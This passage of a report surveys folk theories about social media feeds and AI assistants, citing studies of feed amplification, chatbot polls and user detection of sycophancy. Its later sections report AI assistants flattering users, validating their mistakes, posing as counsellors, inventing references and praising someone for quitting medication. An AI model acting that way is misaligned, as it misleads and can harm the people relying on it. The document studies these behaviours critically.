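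Users can also infer how posts are ranked from what they believe the company wants. One student DeVito and colleagues interviewed thought that Instagram put celebrities and verified accounts at the top because "they're getting money for it". She had no direct evidence about the ranking and was reasoning from what she took to be the company's commercial interest.

### Why so few theories mention the training target

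Malhotra's participants came closest to naming a training target with the remark that "algorithms are built to make you keep wanting more". This could refer to what Instagram hopes to achieve or to what its engineers measure, and it could describe a system trained to increase either viewing time or comments. The European teenagers were even less specific. In the Euroconsumers survey, 57% said algorithms made them spend more time online than they had intended, which is a belief about the algorithms' effect rather than their purpose.

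One exception comes from people who explain algorithms to others. Conference notes on the academic blog snurb.info describe an analysis of 179 YouTube explainer videos. The researchers identified eight folk theories, including a group about the metrics that platforms optimize. People who make such videos are usually more interested in the subject than the average viewer, so their theories are a poor guide to what most viewers believe, though they may influence it.

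Ordinary users seldom form such theories, partly because they can't see how the system scores posts and people. A user may notice that a friend disappeared from her feed after she stopped liking his posts, but she can't see the score the system gave him. She also doesn't need to. If liking a post brings more of the same, she can adjust her feed without knowing whether the system is predicting likes, comments or minutes of viewing.

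Beliefs about what quantity a feed is trying to increase may be rare in the literature partly because researchers rarely ask about them. DeVito and colleagues used a card-sorting task, which produces an account of inputs, while Ytre-Arne and Moe asked about good and bad consequences, which produces judgements. Neither method involves directly asking users what the system is trying to increase. Such beliefs still matter for what people demand, because users would have to realize that a feed measures clicks before they could ask for one that measures something better.

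### Where the theories come from

People build most of their theories from what they see on the platform. DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people, and 25 of them relied at least partly on such observations. An exchange student from Singapore living in the United States concluded that location did not affect her Instagram feed, because posts from friends in the United States did not rank above those from home. Another participant noticed a button for hiding content "like this" and concluded that the content of posts must affect the ranking.

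Half the participants combined such observations with information from friends or the media. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments mattered, because strangers' posts appeared after friends commented on them. A partner later confirmed this, based on a Reddit post. The post may not have been independent evidence, since its author may have relied only on the same kind of observation.

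People who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, and those who relied only on outside sources all had below-average skills. The researchers suggest that less skilled users find the platform's cues harder to interpret. But 25 of the 28 people used what they had seen on the platform, so at most three relied on outside sources alone, which is too few to establish a pattern.

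Friends and strangers also pass theories on as stories. Drawing on fieldwork with TikTok users, Schellewald (2022) argues in *Theorizing stories about algorithms as a mechanism* that these stories help sustain people's beliefs about software they cannot see by prompting them to think about it again. People also pick up ideas about algorithms from the news. Rachel, the user who was angry about her missing friends, first learned of Facebook's algorithm from the *Washington Post*. Malhotra thinks alarmed press coverage may help explain why younger Indians in particular described social media as addictive or polarizing.

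Users can roughly test a theory about their feed's inputs by liking a few posts and waiting, but they can't use the feed in this way to find out whether the company wants them to be happy or just to stay on the platform. For that, they rely on journalists, other people, or reasoning about how the company makes money, like the student who thought Instagram favoured celebrities.

Most people are willing to revise their theories. DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 participants to have malleable theories and eight to have rigid ones, and could not classify the other three. They gave participants extra cards with factors from earlier research, such as location and trending topics. One man tripled the number of factors in his model, while another participant rejected every new card and trusted only personal observation. People with rigid theories tended to rely on what they had seen on the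 platform. The others may have been willing to revise their theories partly out of politeness to the interviewer, but their willingness suggests that a belief recorded in a single interview could change within the hour.

DeVito (2021) studied how LGBTQ+ users revise their theories about a platform when it changes its features or rules. Their revisions depended partly on "perceived platform spirit", their sense of what the platform is for and what it values. Beliefs about the platform's purpose therefore helped these users interpret later changes.

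### Differences between countries, and the limits of the samples

There is little cross-country evidence. *What is an algorithm?* compares what 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States associated with the word "algorithm". People in both countries broadly understood that algorithms work automatically, and they did not see themselves as taking an active part. Americans offered more ideas about what algorithms are and do, and described themselves in even more passive terms. If people answered in their own languages, some of the difference in passivity may come from how German and English express it.

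Malhotra's Indian interviewees thought that their friends' activity affected their own feeds, and that private WhatsApp messages or conversations in the room could too. Malhotra connects the first belief to the importance of interdependence in Indian culture. That may be part of the explanation, but DeVito and colleagues heard much the same theory from an American student who saw strangers' posts because friends had commented on them. Other beliefs were more distinctively Indian. One woman said Instagram could predict what she wanted because "they have my *kundli*", her Vedic birth chart. Another participant invoked karma to explain why Indians might hold users responsible for what their feeds show them.

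These participants were not typical of India. Twenty-four of the 30 lived in Delhi, most were upper middle class, and Malhotra found them partly through personal connections. Several contrasted their own knowledge with the ignorance of "the masses", and Malhotra suggests they may have done this to mark their status in front of an interviewer of the same class. Research elsewhere outside the West is growing. For example, *Oscillation Between Resist and to Not?* (Lin, 2025) studies how users of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, understand and resist its selection of videos.

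The Western studies also have limits. Eslami and colleagues used quotas to match the US population on sex, age, race and income, but they recruited around a single university town. DeVito and colleagues interviewed people aged 19 to 25 on and near one Midwestern campus. Such interviews can show that a theory exists and how people reason with it, but not how common it is. The Norwegian survey used a representative sample, but its questions covered algorithms in the media generally, so the five theories it identified are not specifically about social media feeds.

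The best-known list is also tied to one product at one time. The 40 people in Illinois were mainly explaining why their feeds showed some friends and not others. Theories such as fresh blood or loud and quiet friends make little sense on TikTok, where most videos come from strangers.

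## How accurate are people's beliefs about feeds?

People are good at predicting what a feed will show when it follows one familiar rule, but bad at it when the feed combines several signals, as those on large platforms do. Some of their beliefs about what kinds of posts feeds spread are more accurate. An audit of Twitter supports the common view that its algorithm favoured angry and hostile posts, though the evidence that feeds make people more polarized is mixed.

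### Which algorithms can people predict?

The prediction experiment by Popowski and colleagues tested 1,250 American participants on 25 ranking algorithms. In the exposure phase, each participant spent at least a minute studying a feed of 12 or more political posts, half from the top of the algorithm's ranking and half from the bottom. The feed showed each post's text, date, likes, replies, retweets and views. In the training phase, participants answered ten questions about which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the test phase, they answered 30 more questions without feedback. They earned $5, plus ten cents for every correct answer beyond 15.

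The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm was available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind, compact if people can grasp it as a single concept, and aligned if the person and the algorithm apply that concept in the same way. "Aligned" here doesn't mean that the algorithm serves anyone's interests. Ranking posts by abusiveness counted as aligned because people and the software largely agreed about what was abusive.

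| What the algorithm ranked by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality, as rated by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most likes, with random errors added | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants answered 85% of questions correctly when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it did not, which is barely better than guessing. They scored 79.6% on the hardest algorithm that met all three conditions and 61.6% on the easiest one that didn't. They did not score significantly better on algorithms that met one or two conditions than on those that met none.

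The amount of computation an algorithm used made little difference to how well people could predict it. They could predict a large language model's judgements of writing quality, but not a ranking by the proportion of a post's punctuation marks that were commas, which takes only simple arithmetic. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and some of the algorithms were contrived, but the researchers had preregistered the study and its main hypothesis.

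### Right predictions from wrong theories

Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked, and the researchers scored how closely each description matched the real rule. Only 133 of the 1,250 descriptions were a strong or complete match. Of these, 125 came from people whose algorithm met all three conditions and eight from everyone else. Popowski and colleagues report these as 61% and under 1% of each group. The 61% looks too high, because five algorithms met all three conditions and each had about 50 participants, but the gap is very large even if the correct figure is about half. Participants gave their descriptions after the test. Those who described the rule exactly had answered 97.5% of the questions correctly, so the hard part was finding the rule rather than applying it.

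About 8% of participants scored 80% or more even though their theory had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One woman got 87% right by putting the shorter post first, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Two others scored almost perfectly by marking down posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

They succeeded because the signals were correlated. In the pairs that participants saw, ranking by retweets, replies or views always produced the same order as ranking by likes. Ranking the less abusive post first matched ranking by writing quality 85% of the time.

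People have many more chances to make this mistake with real feeds, which use signals that users cannot see, such as how long other people looked at a post. Suppose a feed ranks videos by predicted viewing time, and the videos that hold people's attention also tend to attract comments. A user who thinks the feed rewards comments will see her theory confirmed every day. She could discover her error only from a video for which one is high and the other is low, such as a long tutorial that people watch to the end without commenting. The game-playing agent that learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin went wrong in a similar way. Someone's ability to predict a feed is therefore weak evidence that they know its training target.

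Participants also tended to fall back on familiar explanations. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used engagement anyway, and 17% saw a political slant that the researchers had not built in. When practice questions contradicted their theory, more than 50 people added factors to it. One person ended up listing views, retweets, dates and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, without saying how these combined. Such a theory is almost impossible to disprove and of little use for prediction.

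On Facebook or X, "engagement" would have been a good guess, so many people may be roughly right about real feeds simply because engagement is the first thing that comes to mind. But they don't know which actions count or how much weight each one gets. Popowski and colleagues suspect that this causes much of the confusion about feeds. They suggest that platforms could reveal a post's hidden score or explain the weights more precisely, but companies may refuse because this would help people game the ranking.

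The 54% does not estimate how well people understand Instagram. The test was easier than real life in some ways, since it compared posts from opposite ends of the ranking, all on one subject. But participants had only 20 minutes to learn, while real users have months and can learn from one another. The experiment also left out personalized algorithms, for which "it picks what I like" may be a simple and fairly accurate model.

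### Do feeds amplify divisive posts?

Users can misunderstand how a feed ranks posts and still know what it spreads. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues surveyed 511 Americans, matched to the national population on age, gender and race or ethnicity. Respondents thought divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but were unlikely to. These views were only weakly related to respondents' politics or how much they used social media.

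Posts can go viral without help from an algorithm. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that users were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) argue in *The Psychology of Virality* that similar kinds of information spread offline too, and that people often dislike what they widely share. To measure the algorithm's effect, researchers have to compare the posts it shows users with the posts the same users would see without it.

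*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in a random order and asked what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made the user feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

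Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets typically varied). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. GPT-4 rated the tweets' content similarly, so the result does not depend only on how users interpreted them.

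The researchers' own expectations were partly wrong. They expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms want people to come back. Readers felt more of all four emotions.

These findings support the public's belief about divisive content, at least for Twitter in early 2023. They also cast doubt on the belief that a feed shows people what they want. Users liked the tweets in the algorithmic feed only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform when an algorithm ranked their feed.

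Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 that the user had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about the same amount towards the other side.

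When tweets were equally welcome, ranking the less hostile ones first greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. A real platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so its results could differ. Still, the simulation complicates the consensus in the survey by Rathje and colleagues, because people may agree that platforms should not spread divisive posts and yet welcome a post that attacks their opponents.

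*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict Milli and colleagues' audit. In late 2023, Wang and colleagues had 243 people use only X's algorithmic feed for one week and only its chronological feed for another. The algorithmic feed showed people fewer links to news, and the news sources were less extreme and less in line with the user's own politics. The two audits are compatible because Wang and colleagues rated the outlets that feeds linked to, while Milli and colleagues rated the tweets. A furious tweet with no link, or with a link to a moderate newspaper, would count as furious only in Milli and colleagues' audit.

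Wang and colleagues also found that people whose feeds contained more conservative news described their feeds as more conservative, and the same held for liberal news. But what they saw did not change their opinion about whether X's algorithm favoured conservatives or liberals. People seem to notice what is in their own feeds without revising their beliefs about the algorithm, though three weeks is a short time for beliefs to change.

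### Do feeds change what people think?

Good evidence from 2023 supports the belief that X's algorithm leans to the right. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks that summer. 4,965 people completed the study. In feeds collected from a smaller group, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1.0. This does not show that Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022, wanted the algorithm to lean right. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found it already favoured right-wing content under Twitter's previous ownership.

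Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one also made people more conservative about policy priorities and current events. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also followed a larger number of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it, perhaps because they kept following accounts it had introduced them to. Users who expect to undo the algorithm's influence by switching it off may therefore be wrong.

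Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes a more targeted ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down the feed, and this did change how participants felt about the other side. Such posts can thus affect polarization, even though Gauthier and colleagues detected no such effect from X's algorithm as a whole.

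Feeds can also mislead people about one another. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The researchers built one feed to maximize engagement, and people who used it overestimated the hostility between parties in their network. They interacted with divisive posts no more than other participants did, and hardly anyone in the study interacted with such posts at all. People whose feed gave less weight to the most extreme accounts said they enjoyed it more than people with the engagement feed did. A user who concludes from a hostile feed that most people want hostility could therefore be mistaken, because a small, active minority can supply most of the reactions that an algorithm learns from.

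Many claims about social media's effects on society go further than this evidence. An algorithm can make a feed angrier without being the main cause of anger across a country. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, identify three common misperceptions: that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are mainly responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization.

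### Listening phones, hidden posts and feedback buttons

Some people believe that their phones listen to them to target advertisements. In 2018, researchers at Northeastern University examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found no evidence that any of them secretly recorded conversations, although some sent screenshots or recordings of the user's screen to other companies. The researchers could not rule out listening altogether, since an app that turned speech into text on the phone, for example, might have escaped detection. In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group, an American media company, was advertising a service called "Active Listening", which it said could target people based on what they said near their devices. The company denied listening to conversations, and its advertising is weak evidence that the service worked as described.

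Correlated signals better explain most of these experiences. Someone who talks about a trip to Lisbon has often also searched for flights, or spent the evening with a friend who has. She sees an advertisement for hotels there and remembers the conversation. She is probably wrong about the microphone, but right that companies collect data about her to sell advertising.

Users who suspected platforms of secretly hiding posts, or "shadow banning", have a stronger case. In 2018, Twitter denied shadow banning, which it defined as making posts invisible to everyone but their author. In December 2022, journalists published internal records showing that staff could keep accounts out of search results or trending topics without telling their owners. Twitter's denial may have been true by its own definition, but some users were right that staff were limiting their reach.

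In 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik revealed that TikTok had told moderators to restrict videos by people they thought vulnerable to bullying, including disabled people. TikTok admitted this and said the approach had been wrong. Creators who later told Karizat and colleagues that TikTok suppressed marginalized people were therefore describing something it had done before, though this does not show that their own posts were being suppressed.

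When a post reaches few people, the reason is usually more ordinary than a decision to target whoever posted it. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. An editor who saw readership fall might suspect that X had singled out her newspaper, when the algorithm was demoting news outlets in general.

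Many platforms invite users to correct their feeds with buttons such as "not interested". Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons for *Does This Button Work?* (2022) with data from 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension gave them a button for rejecting videos, which sent YouTube a particular kind of feedback for some volunteers and nothing for a control group. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

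| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The buttons work, but much less well than users might reasonably expect. YouTube objected that it does not intend the buttons to block whole topics or viewpoints, so part of the problem may be that users and the company disagree about what "not interested" means. Users also find it hard to judge such controls from experience. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings did anything.

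### Accuracy about aims, targets and effects

People's beliefs about a company's aim for its feed are most accurate when they are broad. Large platforms earn most of their money from advertising, so a user can correctly say that her feed exists to make money without any inside knowledge. She is more likely to be wrong when she infers a motive from one experience, such as a post that nobody saw, because a deliberate policy and an ordinary ranking decision can look the same to her.

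People's beliefs about what feeds are trained to maximize are usually too vague to be very wrong. "Engagement" is correct for most large feeds, but the word covers both systems that count replies and systems that count minutes, and the experiment by Popowski and colleagues suggests that few people could tell the two apart by watching their feeds. Users can reasonably object to engagement as a target without knowing the formula, but they would need to know more to judge whether a company's new formula is an improvement.

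The public was right that Twitter's algorithm amplified hostility, and may have believed it before researchers had good evidence. Beliefs about larger effects, such as the polarization of a whole country, are much harder to check. A person can see that her feed is angry, but to tell whether it changed her or her country, she would have to know what they would have been like without it.

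## What do users think AI assistants are trying to do, and are they right?

More Americans think a chatbot looks up its answers than know it composes them from patterns in text. Many people never notice when an assistant flatters them. Those who do often explain what they think it is trying to do. Some attribute the flattery to its training, some to a company that wants to keep them hooked, and some to their own behaviour. Each explanation is partly right.

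### How people think a chatbot answers

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, analyses the full dataset, which the institute made public. Asked what AI does when it responds to a question, 45% of respondents said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer.

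Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. Using a chatbot gives people little chance to discover the difference, because a correct answer looks the same whether the software found it or composed it. An invented answer might reveal the difference, but only 51% of respondents knew that AI systems make things up. Users were no more likely to know this than people who had never tried a chatbot.

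The analysis counts only word prediction as correct, which is a little strict. Language models are first trained to predict words, but preference training then changes which words they are likely to produce. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes ChatGPT as using models of both "patterns in textual data and the preferences of human users". A respondent could choose word prediction and be marked correct without knowing about the preferences, which explain why an assistant praises her question before answering it.

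Looking things up has also become a more accurate description of what AI assistants do. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 search queries in 243 countries and found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. Many assistants can search the web too. They still write the answer themselves from what they find, so "the exact answer in a database" remains wrong, but it is an understandable choice for someone who has just watched an assistant search the web.

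The poll also asked how AI systems learn to write. Of the respondents, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers wrote down rules, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last group was wrong about where a model gets its fluency, but they may have understood the human part of the process better than some who answered correctly, because developers do train models on example answers written by people, and human raters influence an assistant's manner.

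None of these questions was about purpose, but what people believe about how a chatbot works affects which purposes they can imagine it having. Someone who thinks it reads answers from a database, for example, may not suspect that it is designed to flatter her, and so may take its praise of her business plan as an objective assessment. The poll did not test whether people who believe in the database are more trusting.

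### A tool that sometimes seems like a person

Many people also describe assistants in human terms, including some who know a lot about them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too, and that one person can hold both an informal account and a technical one. For example, an engineer may know how a model generates text and still complain that it is being stubborn.

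According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term use, people switch between treating a language model as a tool and treating it as something like a person, partly to manage the risks they run into while continuing to rely on it. For example, a colleague's mistake is easier to forgive than a faulty tool, so thinking of the model as a colleague may help someone keep using it after a bad answer. If so, what people say about the assistant's intentions may depend on how well it has recently worked for them.

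Experience seems to affect how people interpret an AI assistant's malfunctions. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. People who had a background in computer science, or who used language models heavily, treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, and found this uncanny. A malfunction can therefore lead people to form beliefs about what an assistant wants, even though it is poor evidence that the assistant wants anything.

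### What surveys find about purpose

Surveys seldom ask people directly what chatbots are for. The *Harris AI Poll* from MITRE, a non-profit research organization, came close by asking 2,050 people whether "the primary purpose of AI is to assist, enhance, and empower consumers". But the question was about AI in general, and respondents could only agree or disagree, without weighing this purpose against making money or holding attention. MITRE summarized the public's view as a belief that AI *can* assist, enhance and empower, which a person could easily believe about a product she thinks exists to make money.

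Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. The survey, conducted in May 2026, asked whether AI ever seemed to do any of several things. Thirty-five per cent said it seemed to agree with them too much, 27% said it seemed to want to keep them talking, and only 6% said it seemed to discourage them from talking with other people. Thirty-eight per cent chose nothing on the list. Users under 45 were more likely than older users to say AI seemed to want to keep them talking (31% against 21%).

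In the same survey, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being and 35% disagreed. Agreement rose with use, from 12% of the lightest users to 53% of the heaviest. The belief that AI wants to keep people talking varied much less with use, between 20% and 29%. Using AI heavily might lead people to think it cares about them, or people who already think so might use it more.

The wording limits what these answers can show, because a chatbot can *seem* to want to keep a person talking without her believing that anyone designed it to. Also, people who turn to chatbots for company are not typical users.

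Among users in general, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 22% had felt manipulated while using a language model. Its sample, also from May 2026, included 1,163 users. The figure was 21% in an early 2025 survey by the same group, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025). OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o between the two surveys, so the episode does not seem to have left many more people feeling manipulated a year later. However, many new users had arrived in the meantime and may have missed it. The figure also doesn't show who people thought was manipulating them, or for what purpose. Someone who suspected political bias would be counted alongside someone who resented being flattered.

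### How Reddit users explain flattery

The fullest record of what people think about a flattering assistant comes from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members and no connection to OpenAI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzes 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that 54,014 users wrote there in the second half of 2025. Few people use the word "sycophancy", so the researchers searched for 73 related terms from the academic literature. They read closely to find themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was. They paraphrased every quotation so that nobody could trace its author.

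Users gave three main kinds of explanation for the flattery. Some blamed training. One wrote that human raters tend to give higher marks to answers that affirm their views, so a model trained to earn high marks learns to agree. Preference training can produce sycophancy in essentially this way. These users saw the flattery as an unintended side effect. Others thought the model had picked up the habit from the text it learned from, because people generally prefer agreeableness to accuracy.

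Many users thought ChatGPT's flattery was a business decision that OpenAI had made to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability. One compared it to social networks, calling the flattery "an intentional choice by the platform developers" meant to "maintain user engagement or satisfaction sufficient to continue using the AI", even at the user's expense. Engagement and satisfaction are different aims. Most businesses try to keep customers by satisfying them, but keeping them by other means may do them harm.

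A third group held users responsible. They thought ChatGPT mirrors what people put into it, so a leading question gets the answer it suggests. One user said that someone who tells ChatGPT they feel unwell after eating a banana and have read about allergic reactions will come away afraid of bananas. If they asked for the benefits and drawbacks of eating bananas instead, the answer would be more balanced. Another user believed that everyone shapes ChatGPT together, and blamed their own liking for affirmation for the sycophantic replies other people were getting.

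| Explanation | What it gets right | Where it goes wrong or outruns the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | Raters' choices are part of the training target, and can favour agreement | Memory, standing instructions and release decisions also affect flattery |
| Business decision | The company chooses the rewards, the instructions and the version it releases | Choosing these things is not the same as choosing flattery |
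| Users' own behaviour | Wording steers answers, and OpenAI has trained on users' ratings | Other people's habits reach the model only if the company trains on them |

One user who suspected that the flattery was a business decision supported this by quoting instructions that OpenAI had reportedly given GPT-4o, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". Such instructions probably matter, since changing them was OpenAI's first remedy when the April 2025 update proved sycophantic. But telling a model to match someone's tone is different from telling it to endorse her opinions, and the only reason given in the quoted instructions is that the conversation should feel natural. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, which counts against the theory that the company wanted flattery that strong, though it could have wanted a milder, less embarrassing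 amount.

Only about 0.05% of the discussion mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical term for the usual form of preference training. If that is a share of all posts and comments, it is roughly 70 of them. The estimate relies on a word list, so it could easily miss someone who wrote that ChatGPT "learned to suck up because people liked it". Noshin and colleagues give no comparable figure for the business explanation, so their data don't show that people on the forum prefer it to the view that the behavior is a side effect of training.

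### How users test for flattery

Many users worked out that ChatGPT was sycophantic by testing it. Some proposed business ideas they knew were bad, and ChatGPT approved them. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, rephrased it, or pretended to be someone else. One user found that ChatGPT would answer a question about dental care or cars and then reverse its answer the next time, and concluded that it was "optimized to agree with the user".

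These tests are better evidence than anything most people have about their feeds. A feed shows each user one ranking, and she can't easily find out what it would have shown her if she were someone else. With a chatbot, she can check in a minute. If it praises a bad plan when she says the plan is hers but attacks it when she says it is a rival's, that is evidence about its learned goal, because an assistant that pursued accurate advice would criticize the plan whoever proposed it. The test doesn't reveal the company's aim, since the same behaviour could result from a deliberate decision or an oversight.

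Memory is a less reliable guide, because people who compare today's assistant with earlier versions from memory can easily get the order of changes wrong. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May became too agreeable, but OpenAI released its notoriously sycophantic update in April. The user may have been thinking of an earlier April version.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.46% of the Reddit discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while 9.96% expressed positive feelings towards it or related behaviour. Some users said ChatGPT's affirmation helped them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. One likened it to "unconditional positive regard", the accepting attitude that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers thought essential to therapy.

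The two percentages come from matching posts against lists of emotional words, so they don't show that opinion was evenly split. A sarcastic "wonderful" could count as positive, as could a complaint that quotes ChatGPT calling a question "beautiful". The researchers also read the posts closely and concluded that people viewed excessive agreement negatively in most cases. It is more accurate to say that a substantial minority valued it, and not simply because they failed to notice it.

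### Whom do people blame?

Reddit users chose to write about sycophancy, so they had already decided that something was wrong. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead showed a set of chatbot conversations to 34 people aged 18 to 29. Each of 11 scenarios had two possible replies, one neutral and one containing a "dark pattern", meaning a manipulative or deceptive tactic that steers people towards something they might not otherwise believe or do. The researchers asked participants whether anything in either reply felt manipulative, without telling them that one of the replies was.

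| Tactic in the reply | Participants who noticed it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Sexual role-play with a child | 31 |
| Unrequested product recommendations | 31 |
| Posing as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Needlessly long answer | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |

People noticed tactics that broke an obvious rule but missed those that resembled good manners. In the flattery scenario, the chatbot guessed that the user had a very high IQ. One woman said she would assume it was right and that she was in the top 1–2%. In another scenario, the chatbot congratulated someone for giving up their medication. One participant found this "heart-warming" but felt deceived after reading the neutral reply, which advised seeing a doctor.

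Participants who thought a reply was manipulative then said who was responsible. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. There are more parties to blame for a chatbot's reply than for a manipulative website, where someone has clearly decided where to put the misleading button. According to Shi and colleagues, people overwhelmingly blame the company or its designers for such websites.

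Blame is a rough guide to what people think a system is for, because a person can hold a company responsible either for wanting its chatbot to deceive people or for failing to stop the deception. One participant thought the company had "intentionally" made the model behave as it did, which is a claim about the company's aim. Another suspected that the model itself was biased, which is closer to a claim about what the model had learned. A third said a flattering chatbot was "echoing your view so you stay engaged", which could refer to the company's aim or to what the model had learned.

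The answers suggest that what people ask for may depend on whom they blame. People who blame the company have an obvious place to complain, while those who blame themselves may resolve to be more sceptical but have no reason to want the product changed. Several participants also felt powerless. One man, faced with a politically slanted answer, said all he could do was stop using the chatbot.

The participants were a small group of young people, many of whom studied computer science or design, and they judged written examples rather than relying on the advice themselves. When they saw nothing manipulative, the interviewer explained the tactic before continuing, which may have encouraged some of them to look for someone or something to blame. The study shows that people disagree about who or what is responsible, but its counts don't show how common each view is among the public.

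### Sycophancy that people miss

Half of Shi and colleagues' participants noticed excessive flattery when they had a neutral reply beside it and an interviewer asking about manipulation. People using an assistant for real work have neither. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied people working without these aids. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty computer models, each with four planted errors, with a different chatbot for each.

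Both chatbots ran on the same language model. A hidden step inferred what the student had misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. One chatbot then validated the misunderstanding, and the other corrected it. The researchers meant the two to behave alike when a student had made no mistake.

With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing every planted error would have brought, compared with 5% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They did rate the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much they thought they had improved, so they had some sense that that session had gone better.

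In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 participants (71%) described no difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Twelve said they had noticed no difference at all, and five mentioned something else, such as the formatting or the depth of explanation. Several of those who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed themselves. One thought they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any.

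The students had good reason to suspect their own questions. They were beginners, and the wording of a question does affect the answer, as the Reddit user with the bananas found. But in this experiment the researchers had built one of the two chatbots to agree with mistakes, and students asked both of them misguided questions at about the same rate, so how the students asked didn't explain what had happened.

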